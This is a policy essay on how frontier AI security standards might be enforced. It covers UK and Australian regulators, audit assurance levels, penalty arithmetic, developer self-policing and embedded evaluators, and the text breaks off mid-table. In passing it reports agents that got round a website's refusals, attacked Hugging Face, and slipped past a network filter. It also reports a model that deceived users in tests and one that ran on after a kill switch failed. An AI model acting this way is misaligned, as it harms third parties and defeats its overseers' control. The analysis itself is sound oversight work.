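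So Britain's lack of mandates may have less to do with immature practices than with AISI's legal position. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and that only legislation could change this. In September 2026, according to a press report they cite, the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days.

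Britain set up a testing body in 2023 and then found that it lacked a power it needed. A better standard would not have prevented this, though supporters of standards-first could take it as proof of their argument. Everyone already knew that a testing body needs models to test, but Britain had chosen to rely on voluntary agreements to get them. A written standard without a law behind it would have left AISI just as dependent on those agreements. Even a law might not have been enough, because the companies would then have faced opposite instructions from two governments. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

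The British government has not committed to voluntary practice either. On the day AISI disclaimed mandates, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). He also announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the amendments would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. The details are not settled, including which organisations would have to report.

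### What happens while everyone waits

Choosing who writes the standards partly settles who will enforce them. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists as candidates a US-led forum proposed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, a US standards body favoured by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, a G7 project led by Japan, the EU's AI Act and a United Nations scientific panel. Each would have different members and a different view of who should comply. If a body run by developers spends three years writing the rules and training people to understand them, a legislature will find it much easier to let that body enforce the rules than to start again.

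Auditing can also begin before a standard exists. Under a voluntary commitment that the White House and leading developers released in 2026, each company promises "robust internal controls" and hires an outside auditor to evaluate them. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* supports letting companies choose their own auditors without a government licence, but objects that the government's role remains unclear. Until someone defines "robust", each auditor will have to decide what it means while being paid by the company it audits.

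Whoever writes a standard can shape it to suit themselves, and a later enforcer inherits the result. For example, a committee that wants a theft to last at least 1,000 days would set the limit on outgoing data from the previous section at 2 gigabytes a day for weights of 2,000 gigabytes. A company with a popular chatbot will say that it can't serve its customers within that limit, and may persuade the committee to accept 100 gigabytes. Even if an independent regulator then enforced the rule perfectly, a thief could take the entire file in under three weeks. A standard's scope matters as much as its numbers. OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and leave out how the company uses a finished model internally or releases it to customers. That is a reasonable choice for a company describing part of its own work, but an enforcer that adopted the guidelines unchanged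 would have no rules for a released agent.

Hiring is also slow. AISI has attracted strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies, but it has had three years to do so. When Australia announced its regulator, the head of the Australian Computer Society (ACS), which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" (quoted in ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). His question applies whether the standards or the regulator comes first. A government that waits for the standards before it hires anyone adds the hiring time to the drafting time. Much of the hiring could start earlier, because a person who can break into a well-defended network or read an agent's logs will be useful under almost any security standard. It is harder to settle in advance how many inspectors need clearances or engineering skills.

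The standards will never be finished. OpenAI said it expects its own practices to evolve, and Karnofsky (2024) warned in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that research alone could easily take decades to reach a mature understanding of AI risks. If standards must be complete to count as "identified", requiring them to be identified first would rule out enforcement.

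An incident in Australia showed the harm in waiting for detailed standards. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government website that publishes Medicare statistics. The site had refused it access several times before it found another way in, according to *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*, a Swiss news report from cash.ch. OpenAI told the Australian authorities in September, by emailing a public mailbox. Boston 25 News noted that it is unclear whether the intrusion broke any Australian law. A duty to report intrusions promptly would have given the government grounds to act, without requiring anyone to settle physical security standards for data centres.

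Existing law can fill some of the gap. The Cato Institute points out that the US Federal Trade Commission may be able to punish a company that publicly promises certain controls and breaks the promise. But this works only for companies that have made promises, and they decide what to promise.

### Australia announces the regulator first

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced a regulator before most of the standard existed. It also announced six duties for frontier AI companies: maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish a safety and security framework, and respond when the rules change. According to Piper Alderman, the government had not yet defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or a reportable incident, or said how quickly companies must report incidents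 or how large the penalties would be.

The order was less reckless than this list suggests. A review of the Medicare breach had already produced 18 recommendations, and a parliamentary committee had sent the prime minister early advice on 12 October. Each of the six duties reflects a recommendation in that advice. So the government identified at least some of the risks, and the results it wanted, before it proposed an enforcer, and left the precise requirements for later.

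Some of those open details could change what kind of regulator Australia needs. The committee recommended "limited use protections", which restrict how the government can use information that a company volunteers about an incident. Under strong protections, a company could report a near miss without giving the regulator evidence for a fine. The regulator might then need separate teams to receive reports and impose penalties, or a different agency might have to receive the reports. The announcement did not mention the protections, although the government accepted a recommendation from the review to explore something similar. Independent evaluation raises a similar problem. The AI Safety Institute in Canberra could test a model through an ordinary connection, but it would probably have to test the building that holds the weights in the United States, where an Australian inspector has no right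 of entry. The regulator's only leverage would be the threat of excluding the company from the Australian market.

The review also recommended that the government consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by a model, which a company would commit if it had not taken reasonable steps. The offence could be created before any technical standard exists, but a court would then have to decide after the harm which steps had been reasonable, with little published guidance. Companies would have a strong incentive to be careful but very little information about how careful to be.

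The government still has time to settle these points. Mayger (2026) reports in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that the government is writing the regulator into its AI bills. According to the Swiss report, the legislation is expected to reach Parliament in early 2027. The committee's full report was due by 30 November 2026. No start date for the duties has emerged.

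Older regimes followed various orders, and the enforcer often existed before the detailed standard.

| Case | First | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cards | Card companies with contracts they could enforce | A common security standard (2004) | A council to maintain it (2006) |
| US electricity | An association of power companies (1968) | A law allowing mandatory standards (2005) | Mandatory cybersecurity standards (2008) |
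| European Union | An AI Office and broad legal duties (2024) | A detailed code of practice (2025) | Power to fine developers of general-purpose models (2026) |
| Australia | A regulator and six duties, announced in November 2026 | A bill, expected in early 2027 | A start date, not yet set |

Payment cards are the closest example of setting standards before choosing an enforcer, but the card companies didn't have to choose one because they could already penalise the firms they dealt with. A regulator can also take on a rule that nobody had in mind when it was founded. Australia appointed an eSafety Commissioner in 2015, and since December 2025 that office has enforced a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. Stopping a foreign intelligence service takes rarer skills than checking the ages of account holders, so the example does not prove that any regulator could enforce any new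 rule.

### Fixing the outcomes and revising the controls

A middle position is to start by specifying the harms and required outcomes, choose the standard-setter at the same time, and leave the detailed controls open to revision. Hassabis has proposed a similar approach for testing models. In his plan, reported in Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Submission could later become mandatory, and the body would update its tests every quarter.

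A law on agents could work the same way. It could state that a developer's agents must not enter anyone's system without permission, and that if one does, the developer must tell the owner within 24 hours. It would also name the body that writes the technical controls, such as lists of permitted systems and alarms for unauthorised connections. That body could revise the controls every quarter while the two duties stayed the same.

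This deals with several of the objections. Legislators would choose the standard-setter openly, instead of finding out later that one had established itself. The law could take effect before the controls were finished, and the enforcer could hire for the skills that the outcomes obviously require. It could also punish late reporting from the first day, although even this simple duty needs careful drafting. If the 24 hours begin when the developer discovers the intrusion, a company that rarely reads its logs gets more time than one that reads them every hour, so the law would also need to limit how long discovery may take.

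Revisable rules are harder to combine with penalties. Karnofsky recommends releasing risk practices early and improving them through use, much as AI companies develop their products, but his main examples are companies' own commitments. A company can easily abandon its own bad commitment, but if a regulator fines it for breaking a bad rule, it will probably go to court. The enforcer could reduce this problem by fining companies for breaching the basic duties, but first ordering them to correct the fault when they miss a newly revised control. Mitch and colleagues include such corrective plans in all three of their compliance regimes.

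The people who write the standards could still shape them to suit themselves, and frequent revision may make this worse, because a developer's engineers can attend every quarterly meeting while few legislators will read every new version. Naming the standard-setter early makes its influence easier to see, but someone outside the industry still needs the expertise to notice when a limit has moved from 2 gigabytes to 100, and the authority to reverse the change.

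The list of harms can also go out of date. A legislature that had fixed it in 2024, based on RAND's work on stolen weights, would have missed agents breaking into other organisations' systems. The legislature could give the enforcer broad powers of access from the start, so that the next unexpected risk doesn't require a new law. But Fist and colleagues have reason to fear broad powers, because an agency that can inspect everything a developer does can misuse that access. With narrow powers, the enforcer would have to wait for legislation after each surprise, as AISI would have to wait for a right to see the models it tests.

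## What makes an enforcing body credible

Legal power alone does not make companies comply. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can fine organisations that fail to protect electronic health records, and the worst offenders can go to prison. Yet when its officials examined the security of 63 organisations in 2016 and 2017, they judged only four to be managing their risks adequately (HHS Office for Civil Rights, *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report*, 2020). Companies also have to expect the enforcer to notice a violation and act on it, which takes staff, expertise and access.

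### Lessons from older regimes

Much of the evidence on enforcers comes from the RAND study by Mitch and colleagues. They refer to seven US regimes but list eight, covering chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified government work, other defence contracts, cloud services for federal agencies, health records and payment cards. They chose regimes that differ in who runs them, whether participation is voluntary, and whether they protect buildings or data. They don't recommend copying any of them, since some features may come from political bargaining rather than deliberate design.

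The team interviewed 17 people between January and March 2025. Few of them worked at an AI company at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to take part because a new administration was taking over. The interviews focused on which security measures developers find hard and how the government could help, so they are weak evidence about who should enforce standards. The case studies are better evidence, but they mostly show whether organisations complied, not how secure they were, and a company that fully complies with a weak standard can still have its model weights stolen.

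Institutional capacity, one of the four elements that Mitch and colleagues found in every regime, means legal authority, expertise and enough staff. The US electricity association had expertise but for years lacked authority, and some power companies did not fully follow its voluntary standards. HHS had authority but too few people. Its investigative staff shrank by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point it had 60 investigators to oversee more than a million organisations. FedRAMP worked so slowly that some federal agencies used cloud services it had not authorised.

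An AI enforcer would have far fewer companies to watch. If there were ten frontier developers, it could assign six investigators to each with a staff of 60. The difficulty would be finding 60 people with the right skills.

Companies can appear compliant even when the requirements are incomplete or the verification is unreliable. A government review found that the electricity standards did not fully cover the cybersecurity practices that a leading standards organisation recommended, so a power company could follow every rule and still have gaps in its security. In the payment card industry, researchers' tests showed that some of the tools used to scan companies' networks missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

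Enforcing bodies in these sectors can fine a company, withdraw a benefit such as a licence or contract, or publicise the violation. The force of each threat depends on what the company stands to lose. A nuclear operator cannot run its plant without a licence, but a contractor that finds the rules for classified work too burdensome can look for other customers. HHS lists breaches affecting more than 500 people on a public web page, often called the "wall of shame". Publicity hurts most where patients or customers can go elsewhere or sue.

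Mitch and colleagues drew on these lessons when they judged four approaches to securing frontier AI.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | High |
| Security conditions for selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
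| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low | Low |

The original table scores how well each approach minimises the burden, so the last column here reverses its wording. The industry body's "low" is doubtful, because the study elsewhere describes its burden as moderate.

Security and compliance get the same rating in every row, apparently because the team inferred both from how strongly each approach pushes companies to take part. An enforcer that companies cannot avoid can demand more of them, while a voluntary one has to keep its standards low enough to attract members. That is a good argument, but the two columns should not count as two separate findings in its favour. The health rules are also mandatory government standards, and most of the organisations audited in 2016 and 2017 broke them, so the "high" ratings depend on an enforcer that checks compliance.

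### What happens when companies vouch for themselves

In the early years of the health rules, HHS relied mainly on organisations' assessments of their own security and rarely audited anyone without a complaint or a breach. For the 2016–17 audits, it selected 166 organisations at random from a range of categories, and most were health care providers. It examined 63 of these organisations on their security duties to analyse and manage the risks to electronic records. Each had ten working days to send its documents. Officials then scored it from 1, for full compliance, to 5, for no evidence of a serious attempt to comply.

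| Duty | Scored 1 or 2 (adequate) | Scored 3 or 4 (inadequate or negligible) | Scored 5 (no serious attempt) | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | 9 | 41 | 13 | 86% |
| Risk management | 4 | 43 | 16 | 94% |

HHS also audited 41 companies, such as billing firms, that handle records for health organisations. Of these, 88 per cent failed on risk management, according to Healthcare Innovation's *OCR HIPAA Audit Report Highlights Risk Management Shortcomings* (2020).

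The other 103 health organisations faced questions about privacy and breach notices, and did much better on some duties that outsiders can observe. Three-quarters of those with a relevant website had posted their privacy notice properly, and a similar share told patients about breaches on time. Outsiders can notice a missing web page without the inspection needed to discover that a hospital never analysed its security risks. But visibility does not explain all the results, since about 89 per cent fell short on giving patients access to their own records, which patients surely notice.

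These figures probably overstate how badly a frontier developer would do. HHS chose to audit duties on which it expected weak results, and more than half of the providers were individual practitioners or practices, many of which probably had no security team. The audits also covered only documents, so an organisation with good security and poor paperwork could fail. But the figures show that a legal duty combined with self-assessment can leave most organisations out of compliance. Audits alone did not solve the problem either, since a pilot round in 2012 had found the same weaknesses in risk analysis and risk management.

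In a second example, the Pentagon initially let defence contractors attest to their own compliance with its rules for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. Contractors then reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, and the Secretary of Defense requested an audit. The resulting *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019), by the DoD Office of Inspector General, examined whether contractors had adequate security controls on their own networks.

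The auditors selected 26 contractors, but only nine had contracts they could evaluate, according to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a summary by a defence industry association. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that ten contractors had weaknesses, so the published counts do not agree. Nine or ten companies are too few to calculate a failure rate for the whole industry. But the failures were basic. Some contractors did not use multi-factor login, which RAND expects even at SL1.

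MeriTalk also reported that the Pentagon had no process for verifying that contractors complied. The inspectors suggested that contracts include a right to audit, so that officials could examine a company's network. An AI enforcer would need the same right from the start, since a developer with something to hide is unlikely to grant it later.

The Pentagon has since moved towards outside assessment, but its interim rule of 2020 did not apply to existing contracts. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) warned that problems at existing contractors could go undetected. Under the programme's final rule of October 2024, many contractors must pass an independent assessment to win a contract, as Mitch and colleagues explain. An AI regulator that inspected only new models would leave a similar gap, because a developer's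 older weights would remain on machines that nobody had checked.

### How much an audit can establish

Outside assessment can mean anything from a few weeks of testing a chatbot to years of access to a company's internal records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want assessors to state which kind they have done. They define frontier AI auditing as a process in which outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously check a developer's safety and security claims, and check its practices against relevant standards. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4.

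The AAL levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, while RAND's SL1 to SL5 describe how secure the developer is. An auditor could establish with AAL-3 confidence that a company's security is very poor.

| Level | Access | Evidence | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system for a few weeks, in several versions and with its safety filters on or off, plus the model's written reasoning and a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests and the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems |
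| AAL-2 | Several months with key systems, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, and staff in several departments | Repeats of the company's own tests, interviews, checks that the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years with every model, process and relevant employee | Continuous monitoring of training runs and computing use | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion |
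| AAL-4 | Permanent and complete, for several independent teams | Logs that reveal tampering, unannounced inspections, physical tests of hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights shows what each level adds. At AAL-1, the auditor would read the company's policy and ask whether the company follows it. At AAL-2, the auditor would sample recorded copies, look for both approvals and interview the engineers involved. This would expose careless record-keeping, but the sample would not include unrecorded copies. At AAL-3, the auditor would monitor the records continuously and could examine any machine. An AAL-4 team would assume that the company might have falsified the records, and would inspect the hardware that produces them.

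Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be practical by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but said heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2 and several million dollars a year at higher levels, though they call these figures very uncertain.

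Most existing assessments fall short of even the lower levels. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed existing practice in December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer. They tested models at a single point in time, often under confidential contracts, and developers then changed the models without inviting them back. They seldom examined how the company was run. Participation was voluntary, so an evaluator who annoyed a developer could lose access. METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk was one of the few exceptions, and Brundage and colleagues count it among the first AAL-1 audits.

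Gaps in what an audit covers matter more for security than for a model's behaviour. A company may protect its public interface well but leave the machines that store its weights exposed. An auditor who tests only the interface could write an accurate report that still misleads customers about the company's security. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an internal test, which an assessment of a released product would not have covered.

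Deep access creates its own risks, because a foreign intelligence service can bribe an auditor who is able to examine the weights, or break into the auditor's account. Brundage and colleagues propose having auditors work at the company's premises or on monitored devices, and splitting the work so that no single team sees everything. Some software lets an auditor test a model while protecting both sides' secrets, but its developers have so far tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

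Auditors with complete access can also fail. Enron and Wirecard both had financial auditors, and Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on auditors' dependence on a few large clients. This danger is acute in frontier AI because there are so few developers to audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and at AAL-3 they want someone other than the developer to pay for the audit. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

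Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems or test products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they may benefit if demand for audits grows. No one has yet shown how many more violations an AAL-2 audit catches than an AAL-1 audit, so it is hard to know how much benefit the extra spending brings. The case for the higher levels rests mostly on reasoning, for example that an auditor cannot find an unrecorded copy by reading a policy.

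### How large a penalty has to be

A developer that weighs costs against benefits will break a rule if this saves more than it expects to lose. A penalty F therefore deters it only if

p × F > S

where p is the chance that the enforcer detects the violation and S is the saving from non-compliance. Suppose that skipping a control, such as a separate secure building for the weights, saves $300 million, and that the chance of detection is 0.3. The penalty must then exceed $300 million ÷ 0.3, or $1 billion. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a fine equal to the saving is too small: the company would pay it less than a third of the time.

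Better detection reduces the penalty needed.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a $300 million saving |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than $3 billion |
| 30% | More than $1 billion |
| 60% | More than $500 million |
| 90% | More than $333 million |

If better audits raised the chance of detection from 30 to 60 per cent, the necessary penalty would fall by half a billion dollars. Spending even several million dollars a year on auditing would be cheap by comparison, and would probably win political support more easily than a billion-dollar fine.

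The calculation assumes that every detected violation leads to the penalty. If inspectors catch 60 per cent of violations but the enforcer fines only half of the companies they catch, the chance of a fine is back to 30 per cent and the fine must again exceed $1 billion. Mitch and colleagues found that enforcers in the older regimes usually gave a company a deadline to correct the fault and reserved penalties for serious, repeated or wilful violations.

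Leniency makes sense for an honest mistake. But if a developer knows that a first offence will only bring an order to install the missing control, it has a strong incentive to wait until it is caught. At worst, it spends the $300 million a few years late. An enforcer could avoid this by offering corrective plans to companies that report their own faults and fining those that conceal them. Brundage also wants the law to encourage companies to report mistakes honestly.

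Legal limits on fines can make deterrence impossible. RAND's model statutory regime, for instance, would cap total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 per cent. At 2 per cent, only a company with annual revenue above $50 billion could be fined more than $1 billion.

Fines are not the only cost of getting caught. If R is the business a company loses through damage to its reputation, and M is what it loses when the enforcer withdraws a contract or access to a market, the condition becomes

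p × (F + R + M) > S

With a 30 per cent chance of detection, the fine, the lost customers and the cancelled government contracts must together cost the company more than $1 billion to deter a violation. If worried customers would take away $200 million of business and the government would cancel contracts worth $300 million, a fine of just over $500 million would be enough. The company loses those customers only if someone publishes the violation. The loss of contracts deters only if the company believes the government would really cancel them, which is doubtful when officials depend on the company's model and have no good substitute.

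A developer may also save much more by not complying than the price of the control. If skipping the secure building lets it release its model months before its rivals, the saving includes the profits of being first. If the total saving is $2 billion and the rate of detection is the same, the developer's losses if caught would have to exceed $6.7 billion to deter it. An enforcer is unlikely to impose a fine that large, so it may need the power to halt training or delay the release, which would remove the developer's head start.

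The formula also assumes that companies break the rules on purpose. Many of the health organisations that failed their audits may not have known how to analyse their risks, and a larger fine would not have given them that knowledge. Frontier developers have more expertise, but even their engineers may not know how to stop a foreign intelligence service. A credible enforcer also has to be able to give good advice on such problems.

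### A checklist for any enforcing body

An enforcing body's strength in one respect does not make up for weakness in another. HHS had legal authority but too few investigators, and an enforcer with excellent inspectors would do no better if the companies it inspected could choose its directors. A decision-maker can ask six questions about any proposed body, whether developers or officials run it.

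| Condition | Question to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can it make an unwilling company comply? | A company can leave and lose nothing |
| Independence | Who pays for it, and who appoints and dismisses its leaders? | A few developers provide most of its money or choose its board |
| Expertise | Can its staff test a well-defended network and judge a security plan, and are there enough of them? | It has to accept the developer's word on technical matters |
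| Access | Can it enter buildings, read logs and interview employees, including those working on unreleased models? | It sees only released products or documents that the developer selects |
| Sanctions in use | What did it do about the last serious violations it found? | It has never penalised a large company, or its penalties are smaller than the savings |
| Power to revise standards | Can it tighten a rule without a new law or the developers' consent? | Its guidance is years out of date, or members can veto stricter limits |

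## Letting each developer enforce its own commitments

A developer that polices itself first publishes a framework listing the dangerous capabilities it will test for, the threshold for each, and the protection it will apply if a model crosses one. Suppose the company's testers find that a new model can carry out most of a cyberattack without human help. If that crosses a threshold, the framework calls for stronger security before release or, for the most dangerous capabilities, before further training. An internal team checks that the controls work and reports to senior managers, who decide whether to go ahead. A board committee oversees them.

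At OpenAI, for example, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. The board also has a Safety and Security Committee. All of these people answer to the company, so the arrangement depends on whether managers will accept an expensive delay when a test gives an unwelcome result.

### What the three frameworks promise

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all link security to capability, but they differ in how precisely they describe the protection.

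| Framework | What triggers stronger security | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0 (February 2026) | The company's own judgment of the risk, explained in regular risk reports | Existing controls against thieves other than a state that singles the company out, with further improvements as goals in a public roadmap |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (April 2025) | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Layered defences, restricted access and outside security audits, before release for High models and also during development for Critical ones |
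| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3 (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels", for example in cyberattacks or automated AI research | Recommended security in line with RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the capability |

An outsider could check Google DeepMind's framework most easily, because it uses RAND's security levels, each of which specifies an attacker. But the company presents these levels as recommendations. OpenAI describes kinds of control without saying how strong an attacker they must stop, so both modest and expensive versions could satisfy the text. If Anthropic misses a goal in its roadmap, it has fallen behind its plans but hasn't broken a rule. None of the three companies promises SL5, which RAND considered unattainable in 2024.

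The companies' commitments can also depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind warns that some of its measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones, because the measures would otherwise do little good. This reasoning is fair, since a thief who can steal an equally capable model from a less secure company gains little from attacking a more secure one. But if every company waits for the others, none of them has to adopt the expensive measures.

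### Why a developer might police itself well

Developers know their own systems best. Their engineers know which machines hold the weights and which agents are running, and they can stop a training run without a hearing or a court order. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's review of the month, reports that an automated kill switch failed on 20 September 2026 and an AI model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. The failure was embarrassing, but an outside inspector would probably have taken longer than that just to learn of it.

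Developers also have valuable property to protect. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued that companies' natural incentives are already strong enough to keep them to a safe pace without coordination.

Recruitment may add to the pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few did so, he says, other companies became much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's strategy also encourages a race to build more powerful models, and that even Anthropic's own practices are woefully inadequate.

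### Why it may still spend too little

A company can protect its property sensibly and still leave the public exposed. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set out a model that helps to estimate the size of this gap. In one version, the probability of a breach is

P(z) = v ÷ (az + 1)

where z is spending on security, v is the probability of a breach with no spending, and a measures how effective the spending is. Each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before.

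Suppose, for illustration, that v is 0.2, a is 1 per $10 million, and a breach would cost the company $10 billion. The first $10 million spent on security would then halve the risk of a breach from 20 to 10 per cent, and the next $10 million would reduce it only to 6.7 per cent.

The company wants to minimise its spending plus its expected loss, z + L × P(z), where L is the loss from a breach. It should stop when one more dollar of security saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. This happens when

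(az + 1)² = v × a × L

With these inputs, the right-hand side is 200, so az + 1 is about 14.1. The company spends about $131 million, which leaves a 1.4 per cent risk of a breach.

Suppose the breach would also cost other people $100 billion, perhaps because criminals use the stolen model to attack hospitals and banks. The total loss is then $110 billion, and the best amount for society as a whole to have the company spend is about $459 million, which reduces the risk to 0.4 per cent. The additional $328 million would save other people about $988 million in expected losses but save the company only about $99 million, so a company that considered only its own losses would not spend it.

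Making the company pay for part of the damage to others would narrow the gap.

| Share of the outside loss that the company pays | Loss the company considers | Spending it chooses | Remaining breach risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $131 million | 1.4% |
| 10% | $20 billion | $190 million | 1.0% |
| 50% | $60 billion | $336 million | 0.6% |
| All | $110 billion | $459 million | 0.4% |

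Nobody knows the true inputs, but some of them don't affect the factor by which the risk the company accepts exceeds the best level for society. That factor is the square root of the ratio of the total loss to the company's own loss, which here is √11, or about 3.3. It would be the same if the initial risk were 10 per cent or if security cost twice as much, as long as the company still found some spending worthwhile. If outsiders would lose only as much as the company, the factor would fall to 1.4. The case for outside enforcement therefore depends heavily on how much harm a stolen model could do to other people.

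The model leaves out competition, which raises the cost of any security measure that delays a release. It also assumes that the company could pay for all the damage, but a company that goes bankrupt pays only part of it.

### What happened to earlier promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights from outside attackers and insiders. Fifteen companies signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

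Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. For the security of model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero meant that a company had published nothing that earned a point, and some companies may have had good security but not disclosed it to avoid helping attackers. But without evidence, the public has no reason to trust a company's promise. A company could show its security to an auditor confidentially, but the commitments did not require this for model weights.

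A company can also change a promise when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge made no exception for close competition. Anthropic made the change openly and needed no outsider's permission.

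### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, though no law required it. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the company then paused all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models used tools.

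On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had launched earlier that month. Fladgate reports that the update was good at lying to users in internal tests, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". A developer that cared only about revenue would have been tempted to release it anyway.

Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August statement *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In November it announced that it had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It wanted the time to better protect its model weights and improve its models' alignment, meaning how reliably they do what their developers intend. It also promised to wait 14 days before using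 each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable.

Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. The critic notes that Anthropic's new products kept appearing on schedule, and that on 26 October, five weeks before the public announcement, its share offering documents had disclosed a delay of more than a month. Even so, he believes Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law thus gave the public better evidence of the delay than Anthropic's framework did.

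The pauses are good evidence that developers will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety, but weaker evidence about ordinary security. OpenAI acted under intense public attention, after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's postponement is the only one of these pauses whose stated purposes included preventing theft of the weights. It came nine months after the company weakened its formal pledge, so its published commitments were a poor guide to what it would do.

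### Letting outside evaluators in

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has largely carried out its pledge, although the negotiations were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, fearing leaks of trade secrets. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company cannot veto METR's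 findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly challenge them without revealing the redacted material.

OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and published rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But their access is much narrower than an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;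 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
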